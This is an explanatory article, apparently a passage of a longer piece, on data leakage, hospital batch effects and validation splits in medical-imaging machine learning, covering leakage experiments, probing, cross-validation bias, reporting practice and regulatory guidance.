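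Including siblings (training images from the same fields as the test images) raised accuracy by 1.73 points (95% interval 0.95 to 2.51), and every design gained with both 504 and 720 training fields. Without siblings, training on 720 fields instead of 504 (43% more) changed accuracy by 0.00 points (−0.65 to 0.64). An ordinary image-level split adds only 18% more fields, so variety can explain little of the 0.97-point gap on SIPaKMeD.

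The 1.73 points exceed the whole gap because the two experiments differ. In this one, the networks trained on 1,100 crops instead of 3,239, so they probably had more errors left to fix, and every test crop had siblings available. Ghosh and colleagues consider the experiment better evidence that the leak exists than of its exact size.

The gain was about as large for test crops that shared no pixels with any training crop (1.68 points) as for those that did (1.78), so the networks were not just recognising overlapping images. The gain also remained when the team masked everything outside the cell in training and testing (1.86 points).

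### What follows for hospitals

The shared unit here is a microscope field, and Ghosh and colleagues ran the experiment on only one of the two collections where they found a gap. Their result doesn't show that variety between hospitals is unimportant, because the model trained on 504 fields, while many medical datasets come from three to ten hospitals. When Amirian and colleagues scanned one artificial liver on 13 CT scanners, accuracy on an unseen scanner rose with the number of training scanners.

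A similar experiment would work for hospitals. Suppose there are five, A to E, and the test set is a fixed group of patients from C. Each training set below has 600 patients, with the same share of patients with the disease at every hospital.

| Training hospitals | Number of hospitals | Other patients from C included? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 | No |
| A, C | 2 | Yes |
| A, B, D, E | 4 | No |
| A, B, C, D | 4 | Yes |

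Comparing training sets with the same number of hospitals would measure the effect of training on images from C, the test hospital. Comparing the two sets without C would measure the effect of variety. Repeating this with each hospital as the test hospital would keep one unusual hospital from determining the result.

Whether a model's familiarity with a test image's source counts as leakage also depends on the unit used to split the data. A new patient's cells never come from a field in the training data, so training on crops from the same field as a test crop is always leakage. But a hospital that supplied training data will have new patients, and a model trained on its stain has a real advantage on their images. That advantage is misleading only in a claim about performance at a hospital that supplied no data.

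### Changing only the link between hospital and tumour

Training on a hospital's images can also hurt a model if the hospital predicts the label in training but not in use. Kömen and colleagues isolated this effect using patches of lymph-node slides from two Dutch hospitals, Radboud and Utrecht. They trained linear classifiers on features from nine pathology foundation models to separate tumour from normal tissue. Every training set had 30,000 patches, half from each hospital and half of them tumour, and only the pairing of hospital and label changed between sets.

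| Set | Radboud normal | Radboud tumour | Utrecht normal | Utrecht tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, no link | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Training, mild link | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Training, strong link | 2,500 | 12,500 | 12,500 | 2,500 |
| Training, complete link | 0 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 0 |
| Test, always the same | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

The test set reverses the link, so a classifier that had learned only to call Radboud patches tumour would get every test patch wrong. Accuracy was above 90% with no link, dropped substantially with the strong link, and fell below 50% with the complete link, or below 20% for some encoders. Stain normalisation helped most at the two strongest settings, but accuracy with the complete link was still worse than guessing.

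Neither leakage of slides nor a lack of variety can explain this fall, because no slide was in both the training and test data, and both hospitals supplied equal numbers of training patches every time. The size of the fall is less certain, because the test set came from only four slides, each supplying 2,500 patches. The reversed test set is also a harsher test than most new hospitals would be.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, ran a milder experiment on whole slides, with no link between hospital and label in the test data. They measured the link in the training data with Cramér's V, which is 0 when hospital and label are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. When two hospitals supply equal numbers of slides and half of all slides are positive, V is the difference between the proportions of positive slides at the two hospitals. Kömen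 and colleagues' four training sets have V values of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1.

Carretero and colleagues raised V from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, with the number of training slides fixed. Their score is the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V. A model that stays at 90% throughout scores 90, one that falls in a straight line from 90% to 50% scores 70, and one that always guesses scores 50. The table gives the scores for a standard model that weights patches by importance.

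| Encoder | Skin | Lymph node | Breast | Lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.4 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 83.8 |
| KEEP | 82.0 | 54.8 | 85.7 | 83.4 |
| Virchow2 | 88.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.0 |
| UNI2 | 87.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| Kaiko | 82.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 63.0 |

Most combinations lost a lot of accuracy as the link between hospital and label grew stronger. The breast task is to tell ductal from lobular cancer, a difference pathologists can see, and Howard and colleagues found that its scores fell only slightly at unseen hospitals. A visible sign of the disease evidently protects a model when the link is weak, but much less when it is almost complete.

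CONCH and KEEP, which trained on text as well as images, held up best on breast slides, but KEEP had the lowest lymph-node score in the table. The score combines a model's overall accuracy with its resistance to the shortcut, so KEEP may simply be poor at finding small metastases. ComBat lowered the score in 34 of 48 combinations of encoder, task and slide model. Across all 48, the score fell by 0.63 points on average.

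### Present or used?

Retraining under a second split takes time, and some datasets have too few hospitals to allow it. An alternative is to check the trained model for information about the hospital, usually with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the hospital from the model's features.

A probe shows that information is present, which doesn't mean the model uses it. Suppose a model represents each slide by two numbers, its colour and the size of its cell nuclei, and calculates

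tumour score = a × colour + b × nuclear size

A probe could identify the hospital from the colour for any value of a, so its result doesn't show whether the model depends on the colour. If a is 0, a change of stain leaves the tumour score the same, as long as it doesn't affect the measured size of the nuclei.

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether reducing the information about the field in a network's features also reduced the leak. A linear probe on the trained networks identified a cell's field 25.1% of the time, compared with 1.2% from knowing the cell type alone. They then used LEACE, which removes the directions in feature space that a linear classifier could use to identify the field, and refitted the final layer. The probe's accuracy fell to 5.4%, but the gap between the two splits stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 points. Across all their attempts to hide the field, reducing the probe's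 accuracy by 20 points changed the gap by at most 0.1 point.

Training a network called ConvNeXt-T with gradient reversal should have made fields harder to tell apart, but it raised the probe's accuracy in identifying them from 29.5% to 55.1%.

Saliency maps were no better at finding the leak. These maps colour the parts of an image that most affected the network's answer. With Grad-CAM, a common method, 21.8% of the influence lay outside the cell whether or not the networks had trained on siblings of the test cells. The maps changed when the team randomised the final layer, so they depended on what the networks had learned.

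Changing the colours of the test cells reduced the leak. When Ghosh and colleagues matched each test cell's colour statistics to those of an unseen field with the same cell type, the advantage from siblings fell from 1.72 to 0.46 points. Flattening the illumination left an advantage of 1.30 points, and removing the background left 1.17. The networks therefore probably used something about the field's appearance. The experiment can't show exactly what, because the team used the correct label to choose the new colours and the change also made the test images less like the training images. Varying the colours of the training images, a common way to make networks less sensitive to stain, didn't reduce the leak.

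The erasure result is also limited, because LEACE removes only what a linear classifier can detect in averaged features. The networks may have kept the field's identity in a more complicated form. But a developer who trusted the probe would have concluded that most of the problem was gone.

### An untrained network reveals the hospital too

Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, examined what a high probe score means for brain MRI. The study used scans of 546 people from six sites and compared three copies of one network design. One had trained on about 41,000 brain scans, another on CT scans, and the third had random weights and no training at all. A probe then predicted the site from each network's features. Rahbar corrected its balanced accuracy for guessing:

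site score = (balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

K is the number of sites. A site score of 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy. With six sites, a site score of 0.95 means a balanced accuracy of about 0.96.

| Input to the probe | Site score |
|---|---|
| Features of the network trained on brain scans | 0.948 |
| Features of the network trained on CT scans | 0.926 |
| Features of the untrained network | 0.956 |
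| The scan itself, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels | 0.95 |

The probe identified the site as well from the untrained network's features as from the trained networks', and about as well from the tiny raw image with no network. Untrained networks of two other designs gave similar results. The scans already contained information about the site, so the probe's score is little evidence of what training had done. Adjusting the features for age, sex and diagnosis left at least 95% of the site signal in the deep layers. Unrecorded differences, such as head movement, could still account for some of it.

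A probe that gives every model a high score can't identify which ones will fail at a new hospital. In a liver MRI audit, Pritha and colleagues found no clear relationship between how easily a classifier identified the scanner and how well a model transferred.

In Rahbar's segmentation experiment, the information was present and did little harm. A network that outlined brain structures after training on only two sites reached a Dice of 0.84 on sites it had not seen, even though its features revealed the site. When Rahbar removed the site directions at every stage of the network, Dice fell to 0.18. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.83. The directions that carried the site also carried anatomy, so hiding the site destroyed the outlines. (The reference outlines came from another program, which its developers built to cope with different scanners, so 0.84 is not a measure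 of agreement with experts.)

Measures that compare the hospital's signal with the disease's come closer to showing whether a model uses hospital information. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* traced classification errors to images of other classes from the same centre, which is direct evidence that the centre influenced the answers. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a new robustness score, tested on 20 encoders, closely tracks how much the classifiers built on them learn shortcuts. Such a score could help a team choose an encoder, but it would not show how far a particular model's accuracy falls at unseen hospitals.

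Stronger hospital signatures don't necessarily mean worse results. In Kömen and colleagues' experiment, newer encoders such as UNI and Virchow had stronger signatures than older ones, but were slightly more accurate and more stable when hospital and tumour were partly linked.

### A permutation test for batch effects

Developers can also check for batch effects before training any image model, using the test in CohortFinder, a program by Fan and colleagues. The test's null hypothesis is that the quality measurements contain no information about the hospital. If so, a random forest should predict the real hospital labels from these measurements no better than it predicts shuffled ones.

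A permutation test usually repeats the shuffling many times and calculates

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 999 shuffles, none of them as good as the real labels, p is 0.001.

A low p-value shows that the hospitals' images differ in these measurements. It doesn't show that a network will use the difference, because the test involves no network. It also doesn't show that the difference is technical, since a hospital with more advanced tumours may have darker slides. A high p-value applies only to what the quality-control program measures, so a network might still recognise the hospital from some texture outside those measurements.

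Users can also supply an outcome, such as good or poor prognosis, instead of the hospital. If brightness and contrast predict the prognosis, any model trained on those images may be able to use them as a shortcut, or the disease itself may change the brightness. Either way, the result is a reason to compare splits.

*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* uses a different permutation test to measure how much of a score comes from recognising individuals, in Parkinson's disease studies with many recordings per person. Little explains the concern behind such tests in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. A complex model can learn who each person is and which diagnosis goes with them.

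The test shuffles the diagnoses between people, so that all of one person's recordings share the same, possibly false, diagnosis. It then splits the recordings at random and trains the model as usual. The shuffled diagnoses are unrelated to the disease, so an AUROC well above 0.5 must come from recognising people. The test therefore shows whether the training method leads the model to use identity, not just whether the recordings contain it. It works when each person has only one label, so it would suit SIPaKMeD's fields but not hospitals that treat both sick and healthy patients.

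### Removing leaked images from the test set

Developers who discover leakage often delete the affected test images and score the same model again. Vangala and colleagues did this with the popular Nickparvar collection of brain MRI images. They compared every test image with every training image and found that 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a near-copy in the training set. They trained nine network designs and scored each on the full test set and on the 1,140 images without near-copies.

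Balanced accuracy was 0.009 higher on average without the leaked images. The best network scored 0.950 with and without them, and scores changed by at most 0.003 for every network that scored above 0.9.

The design can show whether a network does better on images with near-copies in training than on the rest. The difference between the two scores is roughly the leaked share times the difference between the two groups:

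score on all images − score on clean images ≈ 0.288 × (score on leaked images − score on clean images)

A change of −0.009 therefore means that the networks scored about 0.03 lower on the leaked images than on the clean ones. It can't show how they would have scored on the leaked images without the copies in training. Suppose the leaked images are harder, and a network would score 0.85 on them without the copies but scores 0.95 with them. If it also scores 0.95 on the clean images, deleting the leaked images would leave its score unchanged, even though leakage had raised the score on more than a quarter of the test set by 0.10.

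Vangala and colleagues tried to check whether the leaked images were harder by testing two general image-and-text models that had not trained on the collection. BiomedCLIP scored 0.035 higher on the leaked images than on the clean ones, while CLIP scored 0.101 lower, so they drew no conclusion. They also found that about 29% of the influence in saliency maps lay outside the brain for leaked images and 28% for clean ones, and took this as evidence against memorisation. That evidence is weak, because Grad-CAM also failed to distinguish the cervical-cell networks that had benefited from siblings.

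The 1,140 remaining images were not independent of the training data either. Vangala and colleagues could trace 201 of the original test images to a patient, and 192 of those (95.5%) had another slice from the same patient in training. The link between source and label also remained. Their classifier that used only file properties had a balanced accuracy of 0.959, compared with 0.967 for a ResNet-50 trained on the images.

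Holding out a whole dataset can fail in the same way if the datasets overlap. SARTAJ, another public collection, has 3,264 images, and 82.9% of them are also in Nickparvar, which includes SARTAJ as a source. A team that trains on all of Nickparvar and uses SARTAJ as an outside test would mostly be testing on training images. After Vangala and colleagues removed the overlap, 559 images remained, and balanced accuracy on them was 0.030 lower on average than on Nickparvar's official test set.

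## Which split supports which claim about a clinical model?

A claim that a model works for new patients at the hospitals in the data requires a random or batch-balanced patient split. A claim that it works at a new hospital or on a new scanner requires a batch-separated split followed by a test on outside data. A claim that it will keep working in later years requires a split by date. The batch-separated score can also mislead, mainly because it usually depends on very few hospitals.

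### How close cross-validation came at new sources

Leinonen and colleagues measured the error in cross-validation estimates of how well a model performs on data from a new source. They used electrocardiograms, not images, but their design provides a true score to compare each estimate with, which imaging studies rarely have.

They collected 103,438 recordings from five sources: three in China, one in the United States, and one in Germany and other European countries. The models had to recognise 16 diagnoses and the normal rhythm. For each run, the team set one source aside and did three things with the other four:

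1. They ran random four-fold cross-validation on the pooled recordings, which gave one estimate of the AUROC.
2. They ran leave-one-source-out cross-validation, also with four folds, which gave a second estimate.
3. They trained a final model on all four sources and scored it on the fifth, which gave the actual AUROC at a new source.

The error is the estimate minus the actual score. With each source set aside once, each method has five errors. Their average is the bias, and their standard deviation (SD) shows how much the errors vary. The typical error combines the two:

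typical error = √(bias² + SD²)

The table gives the results for the AUROC averaged over diagnoses.

| Model | Random: bias | Random: SD | Random: typical error | Source left out: bias | Source left out: SD | Source left out: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 0.112 | 0.113 | 0.159 | −0.006 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.048 | −0.030 | 0.034 | 0.045 |
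| Logistic regression | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.062 | 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Boosted trees | 0.068 | 0.033 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

Random cross-validation overestimated performance for every model. Leave-one-source-out cross-validation removed most of this bias, and its typical error was lower for all four models, though only slightly for the transformer. For the residual network, its estimate was still off by 0.137. An estimate that is unbiased on average can be far off for an individual hospital that plans to use the model.

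Five errors are also too few to show that the bias is close to zero. For the residual network, a rough 95% interval around the −0.006 is −0.18 to 0.16. The interval for the boosted trees is much tighter, at −0.03 to 0.04. The evidence that random splits are optimistic is stronger, because the optimism also appeared when models were trained on one source at a time and tested on the other four. Random cross-validation within the training source overestimated performance in 39 of 40 comparisons.

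Some of the optimism has causes other than batch effects. The sources labelled their recordings under different conventions, and one of them pools 11 hospitals, so a "source" here is more a dataset than a hospital. Four of the five sources came without patient identifiers, so random folds may have put recordings from one patient in both the training and test data. A network identified the source of a recording 96.9% of the time. Using the diagnoses alone identified it 62.5% of the time, compared with 42.4% for always guessing the largest source, so the mix of labels partly reveals the source.

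### How many hospitals are enough?

In Baygin and colleagues' three-centre teaching example, accuracy at the held-out centres averaged 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. If the three centres were a random sample of all centres, the 95% interval for the average would be

76.7 ± 4.30 × 14.3 / √3 = 76.7 ± 35.5

The interval runs from 41% to 112%, so we can conclude almost nothing from it. The multiplier 4.30 comes from the t distribution and is large because three centres give a poor estimate of how much centres vary. More patients from the same three centres wouldn't narrow the interval much, since the differences between centres cause most of the spread.

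With ten centres and the same standard deviation, the interval for the average would shrink to about ±10 points, but an interval meant to cover a single new centre would still be about ±34 points. A hospital deciding whether to use a model needs the second figure.

### When five patients decide a comparison

A held-out hospital can also have too few patients in one class to give a stable AUROC. Scanner B2 in the liver study had only five patients without substantial fibrosis and 68 with it, so each of the five appears in a fifth of the pairs used to compute AUROC. If one of those five moves from the bottom of the model's ranking to the top, AUROC falls by 0.20.

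A single patient could therefore make two models differ by 0.20 on that scanner. For an AUROC of 0.80 there, the usual approximation gives a standard error of about 0.08, or a 95% interval of about ±0.16. An average that weights all scanners equally gives those five patients as much influence as the much larger groups on other scanners.

### Scoring below 0.5 with no signal

In the two-hospital example, pooling the scores from left-out hospitals lowered the AUROC to 0.20. Pooled cross-validation can give any model that has learned nothing an AUROC below 0.5 if the share of positive cases differs between folds. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) explain why in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. Removing positive cases for testing leaves fewer positives in the training data, and a model that has learned nothing predicts something close to the training average. The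 folds with the most positives therefore get the lowest predictions.

Suppose three hospitals have 100 patients each, and a useless model gives every patient the share of positives in its training data.

| Test hospital | Positive patients | Share positive in the other two | Score given to every test patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 80 of 200 | 0.40 |
| B | 30 | 60 of 200 | 0.30 |
| C | 50 | 40 of 200 | 0.20 |

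Within each hospital, every patient gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.50. Pooling all 300 predictions gives 90 × 210 = 18,900 pairs of a positive and a negative patient. The model ranks 2,700 of these pairs correctly and ties on 5,500. Each tie counts as half a correct ranking, so the pooled AUROC is (2,700 + 2,750) / 18,900, or 0.29.

Austin and colleagues found the same effect in random data. When they left out one case at a time, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour method, which depend less on the training average, scored 0.48. The effect shrinks as the test folds grow but doesn't disappear. When 100 of 250 to 300 cases are left out, a model that predicted only the training average would score about 0.45.

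Averaging the hospitals' separate AUROCs avoids the problem here too. Austin and colleagues instead remove training cases at random until every training set has the same share of positives. When one case is held out at a time, this means dropping one training case with the opposite label. On 49 public datasets, this raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. In four published medical analyses it added only 0.005 to 0.021, which fits the mechanism, since a model with a strong signal relies less on the average training label.

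Preserved-site cross-validation reduces this bias by balancing the label shares across folds, but removes it only if the shares match exactly. In Austin and colleagues' simulations on random data, AUROCs still fell below 0.45 when an exact match wasn't possible.

### Choosing the split for the claim

Baygin and colleagues recommend first deciding what will be new when the model is in use, such as a patient, a scanner or a hospital, and then choosing the split.

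| Claim | Split | Test patients |
|---|---|---|
| The model works for new patients at these hospitals | Random patient split, or batch-balanced if some sources are small | New patients from every hospital in the training data |
| The model works at a new hospital or on a new scanner | Leave-one-source-out, then an external test set | Patients from hospitals that played no part in development |
| The model will keep working in later years | Split by date | Patients who came after the last training patient |

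### New patients at the same hospitals

Leinonen and colleagues consider random cross-validation suitable when several hospitals develop a model together for their own use. Balancing matters mainly for small hospitals and rare scanners.

Hemforth, Couvy-Duchesne and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic rating of incomplete hippocampal inversions evaluated across multiple cohorts*, studied a variation in the shape of the hippocampus, a part of the brain, on MRI scans from four cohorts. They drew 200 random splits and kept the one in which the training and test sets differed least in imaging centre, age, sex, height, weight, handedness and the ratings themselves. They chose the split before any analysis, so the choice could not favour a model. The method needs no special software but, like Liu and colleagues' clustering, it selects a test set that is unusually similar to the training set.

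If nobody recorded which hospital or scanner each image came from, a random patient split still estimates performance on similar patients. Clustering the images by quality can help prevent an unbalanced split. But the developers can't check each hospital separately, so they can't tell whether a good pooled AUROC comes partly from the model identifying the hospital.

A pooled AUROC can mislead when one hospital supplies most of the positives. Suppose hospital A has 90 positive and 110 negative patients, and three other hospitals together have 10 positive and 590 negative ones. A model that could only tell whether an image came from hospital A would have a pooled AUROC of 0.87. The developers should draw test patients separately for each combination of hospital and label, then report the AUROC within hospital A. The other three hospitals have too few positives for a useful AUROC, and the developers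 should say so.

Two hospitals are enough for this claim, as long as each has its own score. They support no claim about a third.

### A new hospital or scanner

Developers can use leave-one-source-out cross-validation to test a training method while they are still choosing a design. They should use an external test set only once, at the end, to test the finished model.

A good result at a single external hospital could easily be luck if performance varies between hospitals as much as in the teaching example above.

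Hemforth and colleagues tested models on the same 245 UK Biobank participants with and without UK Biobank in the training data. They trained one set of models on three other cohorts and another set on those three plus UK Biobank. Using the same participants removes differences between test patients, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity with the source, because the second training set was also larger.

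When source labels are missing, the first step is to try to recover them, since scan files often record the make of the scanner and slide files the type of digitiser. Splitting by image clusters instead tests how well a model performs on unfamiliar-looking images, but patients from one hospital can fall into several clusters, as they could in Fan and colleagues' experiment. If the labels cannot be recovered, only new data from a hospital known to be absent from the training set can support a claim about performance at new hospitals.

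When one hospital supplies most of the positives, leaving it out doesn't work well either. In the example where hospital A has 90 of the 100 positives, a model tested on A would have only 10 positives to learn from, and a model tested on any other hospital would have only three or four to find. A low score at A could mean that the model relied on a shortcut that failed there, or just that it had too few examples. The developers could still get a good estimate of how often the model wrongly flags the 590 healthy patients at the other hospitals. They could also remove patients until every hospital has the same share of positives, as Polak and colleagues did with speakers, to see how much of the gap disappears. But they would need positive patients from more hospitals to get a sound estimate of recall at new ones.

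With two hospitals, the developers can train on each and test on the other. If the AUROCs are 0.80 and 0.70, the 95% interval for their average is 0.75 ± 0.64, because the t multiplier for two hospitals is 12.7. Publishing the two scores separately, with no interval for hospitals in general, is more honest. Both scores are probably pessimistic, since each model trained on only one hospital. Leinonen and colleagues make the same point about datasets with two or three hospitals, but argue that it is better to err on the side of caution for clinical models.

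### A later year at the same hospital

Hospitals replace scanners, change stain suppliers and update software, and their patients change too. A random patient split hides the effect of these changes on model performance, because it puts images from every year in both the training and test data.

Suppose a hospital scanned 200 patients a year from 2021 to 2025 and replaced its scanner at the start of 2025. A random split with a fifth of the patients in the test set puts about 160 patients from the new scanner in the training data and 40 in the test data. The score then measures a model trained partly on images from the new scanner. Training on 2021 to 2024 and testing on 2025 gives the score the hospital would have seen if it had installed the model just before the change.

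When images are split by date, a patient who returns for a second scan can appear in both the training and test sets. If the claim is about new patients, the developers should remove from the test set any patients who also appear in the training set.

Anonymisation often removes or shifts the dates needed for a split by date. Case numbers assigned in chronological order can stand in for them. If the dataset keeps dates but not hospital names, it can still be split by date, but a fall in the score could come from a hospital that joined the dataset late.

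The same problem can occur when the hospitals' names are known. If the hospital with most of the positives joined in 2025, a split at the end of 2024 puts nearly all the positives in the test set, so it tests the model on a new hospital with an unusual case mix. Limiting the test to hospitals that contributed in both periods avoids this. With two hospitals, the developers can split both at the same date and report each separately. A single cut-off compares only two periods, so it can't show whether performance declined gradually or fell after one event. Moving the cut-off forward year by year can show this, if there are enough patients.

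To support a claim about future patients at a new hospital, the data has to be split by both time and hospital, with earlier years from some hospitals in the training set and later years from another hospital in the test set.

### Keep tuning and harmonisation inside the training folds

Developers often try many settings and keep the one with the best score. That score is too high, even if the split is sound. Suppose 20 settings all have a true AUROC of 0.75, and each estimate varies around it independently with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of the 20 estimates will average about 0.81. Real settings resemble each other, so the inflation is usually smaller.

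Nested cross-validation separates choosing from scoring. With five hospitals, it works like this:

1. Leave out hospital E.
2. Within A to D, leave out each hospital in turn and score all 20 settings.
3. Train a model on A to D with the best setting.
4. Score that model on E, then repeat the whole process with each of the other hospitals left out.

The inner rounds should leave out hospitals too. With random inner folds, the team would pick the setting that does best on familiar hospitals, which may not be the best one elsewhere, just as the ranking of the liver models changed with the split. By Baygin and colleagues' formula, nesting raises the number of training runs in this example from 100 to 5 × (4 × 20 + 1) = 405. They note that nesting adds little when the team fixed every setting in advance and has a large untouched test set.

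The uneven-label bias can also mislead tuning. Austin and colleagues found that it favours models with weaker regularisation, meaning a weaker penalty on complexity. Models with a strong penalty make predictions closer to the training average, so the bias lowers their measured performance more.

The same rule applies to every step that is fitted to data, including stain normalisation, feature selection, the cut-off for a positive result and ComBat. For hospitals in the training data, developers can estimate each scanner's correction from its training patients and apply it to its test patients. A new scanner has no training patients, so the fair options are to apply no scanner-specific correction or to estimate one from unlabelled images that a new hospital would realistically supply before using the model. Ten slides were enough for a simple correction in the Korean stomach study. In either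 case, the report should describe what the new hospital would have to provide.

Harmonisation can also leak labels. Some teams give ComBat each patient's disease status so that it doesn't remove differences related to the disease. If they include the test patients' status, the corrected images contain information about the test labels.

### What to report

To judge a score, a reader needs some facts about the data behind it. The example below uses invented numbers to show most of these facts for a study that left out each of four hospitals in turn. The intervals are approximate 95% intervals.

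| Hospital | Patients | Positive | AUROC, hospital in the training data | AUROC, hospital left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 120 (30%) | 0.88 (0.84–0.92) | 0.84 (0.79–0.89) |
| B | 300 | 60 (20%) | 0.86 (0.80–0.92) | 0.83 (0.76–0.90) |
| C | 250 | 100 (40%) | 0.87 (0.82–0.92) | 0.71 (0.64–0.78) |
| D | 120 | 12 (10%) | 0.85 (0.71–0.99) | 0.80 (0.65–0.95) |

The fall is small at A and B and large at C, while D has too few positives to support much of a conclusion. The averages alone, 0.865 and 0.795, would suggest a moderate fall everywhere. Because the share of positive patients differs between hospitals, a pooled AUROC would partly reward recognising the hospital.

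Several other things belong in the text beside such a table:

- The unit of splitting (image, patient, hospital or date), and how the developers handled patients with several images.
- The hospitals and scanners in each fold, and the share of positives in each fold.
- What the team tuned or harmonised, and on which data.
- Whether the intervals treat patients, not images, as the independent units.
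- The data used to pretrain the model, and any patients or hospitals it shares with the test set.

Overlap between pretraining and test data is easy to miss. A team may split TCGA by hospital to train and test a classifier, but use an encoder that another team pretrained on TCGA slides, including slides from the test hospitals. If the encoder's developers didn't publish their list of slides, the report should at least name the encoder and describe the overlap as unknown.

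### What regulators ask for

In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published ten principles for developing medical devices that use machine learning. Under Principle 4 of MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021), training and test sets should be "appropriately independent of one another", and developers should consider and address every source of dependence, including patients, data acquisition and sites.

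In January 2025, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, issued a new version, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, which the FDA now presents on its page of the same name. The new version keeps principle 4 almost word for word but adds that the extent of external validation should be proportionate to risk.

Neither version requires the test data to come from hospitals outside the training set. A developer has to deal with dependence between sites, but because the wording is "appropriately", how to do so is open to argument. A random patient split might be acceptable for a model that one group of hospitals built for its own use, but it would be hard to defend for a model sold to hospitals in general.

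The FDA's draft guidance on what companies should submit for approval of an AI device is more specific. The FDA recommends that test data generally come from sites that did not supply development data. It considers a single test site generally inadequate and suggests that three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. By the arithmetic above, three sites can reveal a serious failure but are too few to precisely estimate average performance at new sites.

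The draft also covers much of the reporting list. Companies should:

- describe how they divided the development data and kept the test data away from developers
- break down results by site and by imaging equipment
- give confidence intervals that account for repeated measurements of a patient
- name the dataset used for pretraining
- explain how any foreign test data compare with US patients and practice.

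It leaves to the company how to split the data during development, and doesn't ask for known-source and new-source scores side by side.

None of this is binding. The FDA's draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still marked "Not for implementation" in July 2026. A related document that the FDA finalised in August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers changes that a company plans to make to its device later. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October 2026 that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

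IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, an April 2026 draft, recommends that data for training, tuning and validation represent the equipment, settings and collection sites that matter for the device's purpose. If developers can't achieve this, the draft says they should tell users and consider further testing at the hospital that will use the device. Its example of external validation is a dataset separate from the training data, but it doesn't require the data to come from a different hospital. Many researchers would call a test on separate data from the same hospital internal.

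### What the checklists ask for

Under CLAIM, a checklist for studies of AI in medical imaging updated in 2024, authors should state the level at which their training and test sets are separate, such as patient or institution. Under TRIPOD+AI (2024), which covers clinical prediction models more generally, they should report whether and how they measured differences in performance between clusters such as hospitals.

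PROBAST+AI (2025) is for people assessing a study, not for its authors. Assessors answer questions about the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, then judge how likely the results are to be biased and whether they apply to the intended patients.

The CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI checklists set out what authors should report but leave the choice of split to them. A paper can fully describe a random patient split, satisfy both checklists on this point, and still claim in its abstract that the model generalises to new hospitals. A reviewer would have to compare the claim with the split to notice the mismatch.
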